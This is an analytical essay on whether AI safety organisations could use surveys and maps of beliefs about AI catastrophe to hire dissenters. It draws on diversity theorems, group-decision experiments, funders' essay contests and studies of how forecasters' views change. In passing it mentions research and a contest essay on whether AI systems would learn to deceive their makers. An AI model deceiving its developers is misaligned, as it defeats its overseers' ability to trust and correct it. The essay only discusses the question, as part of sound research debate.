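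The low share for values also deserves some caution. Koçak and colleagues answer the worry about unstated values by having the models fill them in, and they note that the adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes. Their method can pick up values, which made up about 30% of the root clashes over AI companionship. But a model that fills in whatever makes an argument coherent will tend to supply a conventional value. Four guests were counted as optimists for arguing that machines could carry life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans die out. The models recorded this as a causal mechanism, but the argument is reassuring only to someone who values such a future.

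Some disputes are about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen's main objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, was that arguments for existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that none of their five types is specifically for disputes of this kind. Informal lists of what divides people over AI often include similar questions, such as whether to act before there is a clear warning, or whether to expect advanced AI to resemble earlier software. Two people could agree on all six of Carlsmith's premises and still disagree on these questions.

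### Whether the maps agree

The three methods require very different amounts of work. A diagram takes months of expert reading and then goes out of date, and in 2021 a reader was already asking whether anyone still used Cottier and Shah's. Carlsmith's list takes a long report to prepare, but each person then has to supply only six numbers. Parsing recorded speech requires no extra work from the speakers, whereas the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours. Parsing isn't quite automatic, though, because Koçak and colleagues say that the instructions to the models must be retested for every new collection of texts or set of models. It also captures only what people chose to say to an audience, and researchers can't ask them what they meant.

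An employer would have to weigh these drawbacks against reliability, which is hard to compare. Carlsmith's format needs no coder because people state their own probabilities, but two people may still read the same premise differently. Cottier and Shah drew their arrows using their own judgment, with informal corrections from readers.

Some disagreements recur across the maps. Whether AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend is central to all three. So is whether people will be able to notice and correct failures, which is a question in Cottier and Shah's diagram, affects Carlsmith's fifth premise and separates LeCun from Yampolskiy. Whether progress will be sudden or gradual appears in the diagram and the podcasts, but Carlsmith has no premise for it and includes it only through its effect on other steps. The agreement is less impressive than it would be if the three maps had been made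 independently, because the people involved had read many of the same arguments. Cottier and Shah's reading list includes Yudkowsky's debates, and Yudkowsky was also a guest on the podcast.

The podcasts add most on the optimistic side. Koçak and colleagues sort the arguments about existential risk under five questions. Two of these, on the speed of progress and on whether people can engineer AI's motives and keep control, correspond closely to Cottier and Shah's diagram. The other three are whether the real danger is human misuse, whether AI would protect humanity or succeed it, and whether precaution is premature. By the researchers' counts, these three account for 51 of the 101 optimistic arguments. Four further arguments hold that a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals rather than pursue a single destructive one. This amounts to rejecting orthogonality, a premise that Cottier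 and Shah left out as uncontroversial. A safety team that used their diagram to interview a skeptic would therefore find that it omits many of the skeptic's likely reasons.

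## Whether a map of beliefs could guide hiring

An employer with a reliable map of beliefs about AI risk could use it in four ways:

- to audit a team, by comparing the spread of its members' views with the spread in the wider field;
- to recruit people who hold views that the team lacks;
- to pair opponents on a project or a decision;
- to divide effort among research approaches that rest on different assumptions.

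Recruiting is the only use of the map that requires the employer to choose staff by their beliefs. The other uses involve existing staff, or outsiders for a few weeks, so recruiting by belief needs a stronger justification.

Auditing takes the least work, since it needs only an anonymous questionnaire. Suppose only one person in a team of 12 puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 10%. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put it that low, and a random 12 of them would include at most one such person about three times in a thousand. The team is therefore not a cross-section of AI researchers. A random team of four would include no such person one time in sixteen, so an audit of a very small team shows little.

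The comparison group matters too. The same 12 people could look ordinary beside the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, none of whom gave less than 5%. An employer should decide which group it wants to resemble, and why, before it sees the answers. It should also ask about more than P(doom), or it will miss differences like the one between Farah and Greta in section 7.

If the audit finds a gap, ordinary recruitment may not fill it. In section 3's invented example, only 6 of the 51 people who joined the field put the risk at 1%. A team of five drawn at random from those 51 would include none of those 6 about half the time. An employer who wanted someone with that view would have to look for them, perhaps outside the field.

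The adversarial collaboration in section 6 is a working example of pairing opponents. An employer could do the same for a single project without hiring anyone permanently.

A team can benefit from dividing its effort even when everyone agrees. Suppose ten researchers all think there is a 60% chance that the main danger is an AI that deceives its makers, and a 40% chance that it is a slow loss of human influence. Each danger needs its own line of research. If $n$ people work on the right line, they succeed with probability $1-0.8^n$, so each extra person helps less than the last. If all ten work on deception, their chance of success is 54%. If six work on deception and four on loss of influence, it is 68%. A manager could assign four of them to loss of influence. Hiring four people who believe in that line of research would produce the same division, and would be better only if people do better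 work on problems they believe in.

### When a dissenter makes the average more accurate

The best-known mathematical argument for mixed teams comes from Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan. If $n$ people give estimates $s_i$ of a quantity whose true value is $\theta$, and $c$ is the mean of their estimates, then

$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

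The squared error of a team's mean estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Page calls this the *Diversity Prediction Theorem*, and it is true of any set of numbers. The table applies it to three teams estimating a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Estimates | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
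| 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 18, 20, 4 | 14 | 66.7 | 50.7 | 16 |
| 18, 20, 60 | 32.7 | 888 | 374.2 | 513.8 |

Replacing the person at 22 with someone at 4 makes the mean much more accurate, while replacing them with someone at 60 makes it much less accurate. The team with the person at 60 is the most diverse and the least accurate. The theorem doesn't show that more variance is better, because changing one person's estimate changes the average error as well as the variance.

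*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that a group's average answer is better in expectation than an answer picked at random from the group, and that this holds for many measures of error besides squared distance. But an employer needs to compare one possible team with another, and this result only compares a group with its own members.

The newcomer needn't be accurate to help. Someone who answered −20 would be 30 away from the truth, further than anybody on the original team, but would bring the mean to 6 and its squared error down to 16. Their error helps because everyone else erred in the opposite direction.

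Hiring more people with the usual view does much less. Page also gives a formula for the expected squared error of the mean:

$$B^2+\frac{1}{n}\text{Var}+\frac{n-1}{n}\text{Cov}$$

Here $B$ is the average bias, Var is the average variance of individual estimates, and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of people, which measures how much their random errors move together. If the bias is 10, the variance 4 and the covariance zero, increasing the group from three people to a hundred reduces the expected squared error only from 101.3 to 100.04.

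This assumes that the employer knows whether the team's estimates are too high or too low. If the truth is equally likely to be 10 or 30, the original team has a squared error of 100 either way. Replacing the person at 22 with the dissenter at 4 changes the squared error to 16 if the truth is 10 and 256 if it is 30, an average of 136. The replacement would reduce the expected squared error only if the employer were more than 65% sure that the team's estimates were too high.

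Nobody can observe a team's shared error about extinction. A good forecasting record doesn't show whether the team's estimate is too high or too low, because in the tournament accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. The best reason to suspect that the estimate is too high is the one in section 3, that worried people are more likely to join the field. But an employer who finds that argument convincing can lower the team's estimate without hiring anybody.

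The theorem is more useful for shorter-term questions. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI's progress on all four benchmarks, so someone who expected faster progress would probably have improved either group's average. An employer could reasonably recruit people who differ in this way, because it can compare their past forecasts with what happened.

### Keeping a neglected idea alive

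A research team also has to decide what to try, and a stubborn minority might help with that even if it makes the team's average forecast less accurate. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) introduces the problem with the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In the 1950s, a prominent study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which turned out to be right about thirty years later.

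In Zollman's model, scientists choose repeatedly between two methods whose success rates they don't know. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to them, then updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Nobody tries the worse-looking method just to learn more about it.

A scientist starts out as if they had already seen $\alpha$ successes and $\beta$ failures with a method, so they expect it to work a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time. After seeing $s$ successes in $n$ new trials, they expect

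$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

For example, suppose everyone knows that an old method works half the time, while a new one really works 60% of the time. Hugo and Ida both expect the new method to work two thirds of the time, but Hugo's belief has the weight of 3 past trials (α = 2, β = 1) and Ida's has the weight of 300 (α = 200, β = 100). Ten trials of the new method then produce only three successes. Three or fewer would occur about one time in twenty. Hugo's estimate falls to 38%, so he goes back to the old method, while Ida continues with the new one because her estimate falls only to 65%.

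If everyone is like Hugo, nobody tries the new method again, so no later result can correct the mistake. Zollman therefore finds that extreme prior beliefs can help a community. Limiting communication can also help, because an unlucky result then doesn't discourage everyone at once. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's work, they never agree, even on the better method. Communities benefit from *transient diversity*, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for each idea to get a fair test and then ends.

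In this model, an extreme prior is one that is held firmly, and it needn't be far from other people's. A survey of credences would record 67% for both Hugo and Ida, without showing how firmly each holds that view. To find the person who will keep a neglected idea alive, an employer would have to ask what evidence would change each candidate's mind, as in the studies of cruxes.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests how far such results depend on the numbers chosen for the models. It finds that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data or hardly any difference between the methods. In easier cases, the community does better if everyone sees everyone else's results. The paper's criticism applies mainly to limiting communication, and it considers the general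 benefit of transient diversity robust across models. It also warns that a real community usually can't tell which case it is in, so it is risky to take detailed advice from any such model.

An employer can also maintain a variety of ideas without hiring people for their beliefs. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the things known to help groups find better solutions do so by preserving a variety of solutions for a while. These include people's inertia, errors in communication and sparse social networks. An employer could let two small groups work separately on the same problem for a few months before they compare results.

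The model fits some kinds of safety research better than others. Researchers who test ways of looking inside a language model can see within weeks whether a method works, so a stubborn advocate will eventually either succeed or give up. Researchers who study whether an AI far more capable than people would deceive them may get few informative results before such a system exists. Ida could remain confident of her answer to that question for decades without anybody learning whether she was right.

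### Dissent in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested whether a group does better if its members disagree beforehand. The most relevant experiment is in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), because the researchers measured people's preferences and then used them to form groups, as an employer with a map of beliefs would.

Groups of three students had to choose one of four applicants for a job as an airline pilot. There were ten facts about each applicant, but each student received only six of them. Applicant C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. All three students saw the same good points of the weaker applicants, but most of C's good points went to only one student each, so C looked slightly worse than the rest to any single student. In a trial run with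 other students, 87% of those who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one student's share.

Each student wrote down a preference before meeting the others. The experimenters then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and told every group that one applicant was clearly the best.

| Group | Chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
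| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement led to better decisions even when nobody was right at the start. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, against 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One group that agreed chose without discussing any facts. The extra discussion brought out more of C's good points, which statistically accounted for the better decisions. The success rate did not differ between groups where one person disagreed with the other two and groups where all three disagreed with each other.

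This seems to conflict with Page's theorem, by which a dissenter whose error is in the wrong direction makes the group's estimate worse. But the theorem is about averaged opinions, and these groups argued until they agreed on one applicant. The argument brought out information that favored an applicant none of them had preferred.

The gain from 7% to 26% is fragile. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen correctly, it would not have been statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement. Groups in which two people favored one wrong option and two favored another succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors point out that the earlier experimenters tried to create disagreement by handing out different information, which often failed to produce the intended preferences.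 The much larger effect of having someone who is right is more secure, but the experimenters couldn't choose at random who would prefer C, so the people who did may also have been better at the task.

For AI risk, the main limitation is that the experiment gave each student facts the others lacked. The adversarial collaboration suggested that opponents in the AI debate mostly know each other's arguments already. Disagreement would probably help a team more on decisions where its members know different things, such as whether a particular model is safe to release.

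Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend including people who disagree in groups that make important decisions. But they say that choosing members by their preferences is practical only if the employer knows those preferences in advance and can choose the group for that particular decision. A permanent team makes many decisions, and the member who dissents on one may agree on the next. Their advice therefore applies better to choosing a panel to review one plan than to hiring permanent staff.

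### Can somebody just play the part?

If disagreement helps mainly by prolonging discussion, an employer could simply ask a colleague to play *devil's advocate*, arguing against the team's plan whatever they really think. Reviews of earlier experiments, cited by Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors, found that this improves group decisions compared with doing nothing, but real disagreement seems to work better.

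Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favored the same option, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Because the participants were employees and managers, the result is more relevant to hiring than one from an experiment on students. But the researchers measured how fairly groups searched for information, and a fairer search doesn't guarantee a better decision.

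Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and rated the solutions people came up with after facing either a person who really disagreed or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first kind of advocate privately held the position they were arguing for, knew that the second didn't, and didn't know the third's real view. The real dissenter produced better results than all three, even the advocate known to believe the argument, which suggests that being assigned the role weakens the effect.

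*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes a related comparison in which participants who faced real dissent considered both sides of the issue, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their own position. Charlan Nemeth, who led this research, suggests in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that one can't argue the same way with someone who is pretending.

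These experiments are the strongest evidence for wanting people who sincerely hold the missing view. They don't show that the employer has to hire such a person, because an outsider invited to a meeting could disagree just as sincerely. None of the experiments lasted longer than a short session, so they also can't show how a team responds when it hears the same objection for the tenth time.

### Paying outsiders to disagree

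Two funders of AI safety work have offered money for dissenting arguments. In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probability estimates about AGI and offered prizes for changing them. It estimated that if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or lose most of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved this figure below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It made similar offers for its estimates of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100.

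Winning the larger prize took less evidence if the argument reassured the fund than if it alarmed it. Moving someone from 15% to 3% takes evidence that divides their odds by almost 6, while moving them from 15% to 75% takes evidence that multiplies their odds by 17. The fund would also have paid for a persuasive argument whether or not it was correct. And since the fund decided whether its own mind had changed, it would have saved money by being stubborn. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Nick Beckstead, who had led the fund, then wrote that it was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

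Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, took up the idea in March 2023. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that would influence the foundation's views on when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The prizes totalled $225,000. An essay could also win by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, because this contest didn't require it to move a probability past a threshold.

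*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries. One of the two top prizes, each worth $50,000, went to an argument from interest rates. People who expect AI to make them rich soon, or to kill them, have little reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect either. Rates were too low for that, so investors evidently didn't expect such powerful AI within about thirty years. Another winning essay argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to learn to deceive their makers by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its tournament, which the foundation considered the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

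When a reader asked how much the foundation had changed its mind, Schukraft said the essays hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". He said he wasn't surprised that the winners were more skeptical than the judges, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the judges' position. The judges had also rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion that the judges still rejected.

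The contest produced good skeptical arguments cheaply, but there is little sign they affected the foundation's estimates. Perhaps the judges already knew the main objections or were hard to persuade. One commenter complained that outsiders couldn't tell which arguments the judges found useful and which they rejected, so nobody would know what to do with the results. The foundation could have avoided this by recording each judge's probability for each premise before and after reading the entries.

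A colleague may have more influence than an essay, because they can answer objections and are still there when the next decision comes up. That is a reasonable hope, but neither the two prizes nor the experiments above tested it. In those experiments, nobody chose permanent staff by their measured beliefs and then tracked how the team performed.

### The cost of disagreement, and the need for commitment

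In the pilot experiment, disagreement added about half an hour of discussion time per decision, summed across the three students. At the success rates in the table, each additional correct decision took just under three hours of people's time, which would be well worth it for any decision that matters. But Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors warn that real dissent can also weaken a team's cohesion and lead people to withdraw from the task or the group. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined the results of many studies and found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. Some of that correlation probably arises because a team whose project is failing has more to argue about. Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that the benefits seen in a short laboratory session carry over to an office.

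How much disagreement hinders work also depends on what people disagree about. Two researchers who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive can often run the same experiment. If they disagree about whether studying today's models can help us understand dangerous ones, they may have to argue about the premise of every project before starting it. An employer might welcome that argument when it chooses its projects each year, but find it exhausting every week.

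A team may also be able to get some of the benefit without choosing staff by belief. Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors suggest that even a like-minded group may discuss things as a mixed one would if its manager invites objections and the team expects its members to criticise each other's ideas. They draw on experiments in which such critical norms improved decisions. It would make sense to try these measures first, especially if an audit shows that team members already disagree but don't say so.

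The other serious objection is that an AI safety organisation may reasonably require commitment to its work. A person who thinks AI risk is imaginary may do careless work or leave, and colleagues may not trust them with difficult judgments. Open disagreement with the organisation's purpose would disqualify someone from representing it in public.

But commitment to the work doesn't require a high P(doom). A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the tournament's superforecasters wanted more researchers working on AI despite their low estimates of the risk. An employer that tests commitment by asking applicants how worried they are will turn away committed people who think the risk is low.

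The same test would let in some of the wrong people. Someone can put the risk at 50% but think technical research is nearly useless against it and prefer to campaign for new laws. The safety leaders at the 2026 summit were also more eager to expand advocacy and policy work than technical research. An employer hiring for a technical team would learn more by asking each applicant which results would make the team's project worth continuing, and whether they would spend two years pursuing those results.

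## Whether a hired dissenter keeps dissenting

Suppose an employer hires Kira, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, to work with Jonas, who puts it at 30%. Over the next few years they see the same evidence and agree about how strong it is. The table shows what their new estimates would be under Bayes's rule for several possible strengths of evidence.

| How likely the evidence is if catastrophe is coming, compared with if it isn't | Kira | Jonas | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
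|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1% | 30% | 29 | 3.7 |
| 10 times as likely | 9% | 81% | 72 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 times as likely | 91% | 99.8% | 9 | 3.7 |
| One tenth as likely | 0.1% | 4% | 4 | 3.7 |

Moderately alarming evidence moves Kira and Jonas much further apart in percentage points, while very alarming evidence brings them close together. Their gap in log-odds stays the same throughout, as with Ana and Ben in section 1. An employer who looked only at percentages might think Kira had hardened her views and later given in, although she had interpreted all the evidence exactly as Jonas did. If the log-odds gap shrinks by more than random variation in their answers would explain, they have seen different evidence, interpreted it differently or influenced each other.

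### When theory predicts agreement

Aumann showed in 1976 (the theorem in section 1) that rational people with the same prior can't disagree once their credences are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

The theorem holds even if the two people have seen different evidence, because each can infer something about the other's evidence from the other's credence. Suppose Jonas and Kira both start at 50% on whether a new model is safe to release, and each runs a separate test. His result is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, so he goes to 80%. Hers is four times as likely if it is unsafe, so she goes to 20%. Once they tell each other their credences, each can work out what the other's test found. The two results cancel out, and both return to 50%.

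Researchers may disagree about catastrophe because they have different priors, in which case exchanging credences won't remove the disagreement. They may also doubt each other's judgment.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different result, which allows people to start with different priors. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two people's probabilities, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the observations both have made so far. If neither person gives zero probability to anything that the other considers possible, both should be certain that

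$$\sup_A\left|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right|\to 0$$

as the number of observations grows. The expression on the left is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event $A$ that they could eventually observe. In other words, their predictions merge, much as Kira's and Jonas's percentages did after very strong evidence.

The condition about zero probabilities is more demanding than it looks, because it covers the whole infinite series of observations. Suppose Jonas is certain that a dangerous AI would pass 90% of its safety tests, while Kira is certain that it would pass 50%. Each gives zero probability to the long-run pass rate that the other expects, so the theorem doesn't apply. Real disputes about AI include disagreements like this one. In the adversarial collaboration, some participants would have found the discovery of dangerous abilities alarming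 and others reassuring.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long it takes for views to converge. Its guarantee is of little use to an employer if the observations that would bring Kira's and Jonas's views together arrive only after someone has built a very powerful AI.

People must also decide how far to trust each other's reports. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated agents who cared only about accuracy but didn't know how reliable their sources were. Communicating in a network and using a common strategy for judging sources could each polarise the agents, and each made the other's effect worse. Similarly, if Kira thinks AI is fairly safe, she may reasonably doubt the judgment of a colleague who keeps predicting disaster, and then learn less from what that colleague says.

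Theory therefore doesn't tell an employer whether a dissenter will come to agree with the team. That depends on how people actually behave.

### The same people, asked again

Most evidence about changing opinions on AI comes from comparing group medians or averages, which can hide changes in individuals' views. If half of a panel raised their estimates from 1% to 30% and the other half lowered theirs from 30% to 1%, the median wouldn't change. To find out whether people keep their views, researchers have to ask the same people twice.

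In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues again contacted all 352 respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and they obtained forecasts from 49 whom they could match to their earlier answers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). In 2016 this group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2062, and in 2019 by 2076. The corresponding date moved only from 2058 in the full 2016 sample to 2060 in a mostly new 2019 sample, although the definition of the milestone also changed slightly.

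The 14-year shift among the 49 was not statistically significant, and it appeared in only one version of the question. Twenty-two of them gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The other 27 gave dates for fixed probabilities. Their median wait for an even chance fell from 47 years to 40, which put the date about four years earlier, since three years had passed between surveys. If these researchers had come to expect HLMI much later, both versions should have shown it.

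These group results don't show whether the people who gave the earliest dates in 2016 still gave the earliest dates in 2019, which would matter more to an employer. Also, only 14% of the people who answered again had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner.

The LEAP panel from section 5 provides a larger comparison. In spring 2026, about nine months after the panel's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists again how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists gave probabilities for the levels of a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

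Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier average, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. One level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. Most of the movement cancelled out in the mean, which rose by only 0.20 among the experts. Some of the panelists who moved had probably changed their minds, while others may have answered the same question differently on another day.

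The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' means also shrank, from 0.36 levels in the first wave to 0.17 in the repeat. LEAP doesn't have its panelists debate each other, so shared news is a likelier explanation than pressure from the other group. People can thus converge on the importance of AI without much influence on one another. The question wasn't about risk, on which opponents in the adversarial collaboration barely moved.

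### Newcomers moved most

A third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, followed people over a much shorter period, a session at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience.

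Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also breaks the changes down by how much people already knew about the subject, in a table that leaves out one person who had known nothing.

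| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Didn't change | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the pattern isn't simply due to people who already knew the arguments having less room to change their estimates. It fits Bayes's rule, because someone who already knows an argument shouldn't change their mind on hearing it again. An employer who wants lasting dissent should therefore prefer a candidate who knows the case for concern and rejects it over one who has never heard it and may change their mind in the first week.

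This evidence is only suggestive. The audience chose to attend, the speaker co-wrote the study, and there was no comparison group. The "experts" rated their own expertise, and only two of the ten changed their answers. The second survey came right after the event, so it can't show whether the newcomers' revised estimates lasted.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Unlike these studies, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) isolates the effect of knowing what others think. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the average estimate of their group of 12, each member's estimate, or nothing about the others.

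When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged. The improvement in the group's combined estimate was small and not statistically significant. The students also became more confident, and the true answer more often fell near the edge of the group's range of answers or outside it. An outsider who took the group's agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

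The members' estimates did improve on average. The Diversity Prediction Theorem from section 8 implies that if the variance of a group's estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error has fallen too.

The team from section 8 illustrates this. Its members estimated 18, 20 and 4, with a mean of 14, when the true value was 10. If everyone moves halfway toward the mean, the estimates become 16, 17 and 9. The mean is still 14 and its squared error is still 16, but the members' average squared error falls from 66.7 to 28.7. If they move halfway again, the estimates become 15, 15.5 and 11.5, and the true value is now outside the team's range. An employer who only wants the team's average loses nothing, but one who hired the person at 4 to keep a low answer under discussion has lost most of what they paid for.

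The result changes if some people move more than others. If the person at 4, whose estimate was closest to the truth, doesn't move while the other two move halfway, the mean falls to 12.3 and its squared error to 5.4. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data in which people with better estimates revised them less. This could let a group improve by talking, as long as nobody has too much influence.

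Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested that idea with simple estimation tasks, such as guessing the number of gumballs in a jar. In groups where everyone saw the answers of the same number of people, the average estimate became more accurate. In groups where a central person's answers reached far more people than anyone else's, the average estimate was as likely to get worse as to get better.

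Like-minded groups can become more accurate too. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, studied politically charged questions with factual answers. According to the university summary *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, seeing each other's answers made people more accurate and less polarised even when everyone in the group belonged to the same party. The summary adds that participants, unlike people trying to stir up controversy, had a reason to be accurate.

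Giving everyone equal influence doesn't reliably help, though. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. To predict whether discussion would help a team, an employer would have to know how the team's initial errors were distributed, and nobody knows that for estimates of catastrophe.

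### From one sitting to several years

A safety team may resemble the groups with a central person, because everyone hears the director's opinion and the director may decide who gets promoted. Lorenz and colleagues note that their experiment left out competition, group pressure and authority. These could make people in an office conform more than the students did.

Other differences point the opposite way. Lorenz and colleagues chose questions to which students were unlikely to know the exact answer, so a student had little reason to defend a first guess. A researcher who has spent years thinking about AI risk has much more reason to defend their view, and may have published it and feel embarrassed to abandon it. The tournament's participants hardly changed their views in four months of argument.

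The type of question also matters. Becker notes that on yes-or-no questions, more confident people tend to be right only when the majority is right. So when the majority is wrong, discussion may make the error worse. He found no experiments on how simply exchanging yes-or-no answers affects a group's accuracy. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question, although people express their views about it as probabilities.

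Even a weak pull could matter over several years. Suppose Kira moves 5% of the remaining distance, in log-odds, each month toward a team that stays at 30%. She would be at about 5% after one year and 19% after three. If she moved 2% a month instead, slightly less than half of the original gap would remain after three years. A laboratory experiment that lasts one afternoon can't show which rate is more realistic, or whether the pull continues once people know each other's arguments.

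### Learning, conformity and departure

A dissenter who changes their mind isn't necessarily a failed hire. If Kira finds a flaw in her argument or sees a surprising experimental result, her employer should want her to change her view. In Zollman's model, too, disagreement works best when it ends once each idea has had a fair test.

*Conformity* means moving toward colleagues' views without a good reason to think those views are better supported. It can be hard to distinguish from learning, because a colleague's opinion may reflect evidence one hasn't seen. But people can go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose Kira thinks each colleague is twice as likely to be worried if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Five worried colleagues who had reached their views independently would multiply her odds by 32, raising her probability of catastrophe from 1% to 24%. If all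 five had become worried by reading the same persuasive essay, their worry should count about once and raise her probability only to 2%. Safety researchers often read the same essays, so they can easily make this mistake.

A dissenter may also stop objecting without changing their mind. Kira might still hold her estimate of 1% but be tired of defending it in meetings. Her employer would then lose the longer discussions that made real dissent useful in the experiments in section 8, even though a private survey would show as much disagreement as before.

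*Departure* removes disagreement without changing anyone's mind. If three people on a team of ten put the risk at 1% and seven put it at 30%, the team's average is 21.3%. If two of the three leave and the employer replaces them with people at 30%, the average rises to 27.1%, although nobody has learned anything or given in to pressure. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* notes that the average of public forecasts can also change just because different people are forecasting. It therefore follows people who have made at least two forecasts, though it warns that some of them changed their definition of AGI in between.

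### How an employer could tell them apart

An employer could learn a good deal by asking people for private forecasts when they join and every six months after that. Someone with no say over pay or promotion should hold the answers. In a small team, a forecast of 1% would identify Kira even without her name, so managers shouldn't see individual answers.

Each new employee would give a P(doom), saying what counts as doom and by when, along with probabilities for the main steps in the argument and written reasons. They would also predict how certain events would change their P(doom). If one of those events occurs and an employee's estimate moves about as far as she predicted, that is good evidence of learning. If her estimate moves toward the team's when none of them has occurred and she can't name a new argument, conformity becomes more likely. But people can't foresee everything that might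 reasonably change their minds, so her written reasons would matter as much as her predictions.

Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of such reasons from the LEAP panel. A team of 12 would write few enough for one person to read them all. Ideally, this reader wouldn't know who wrote each reason or which way the writer's forecast had moved.

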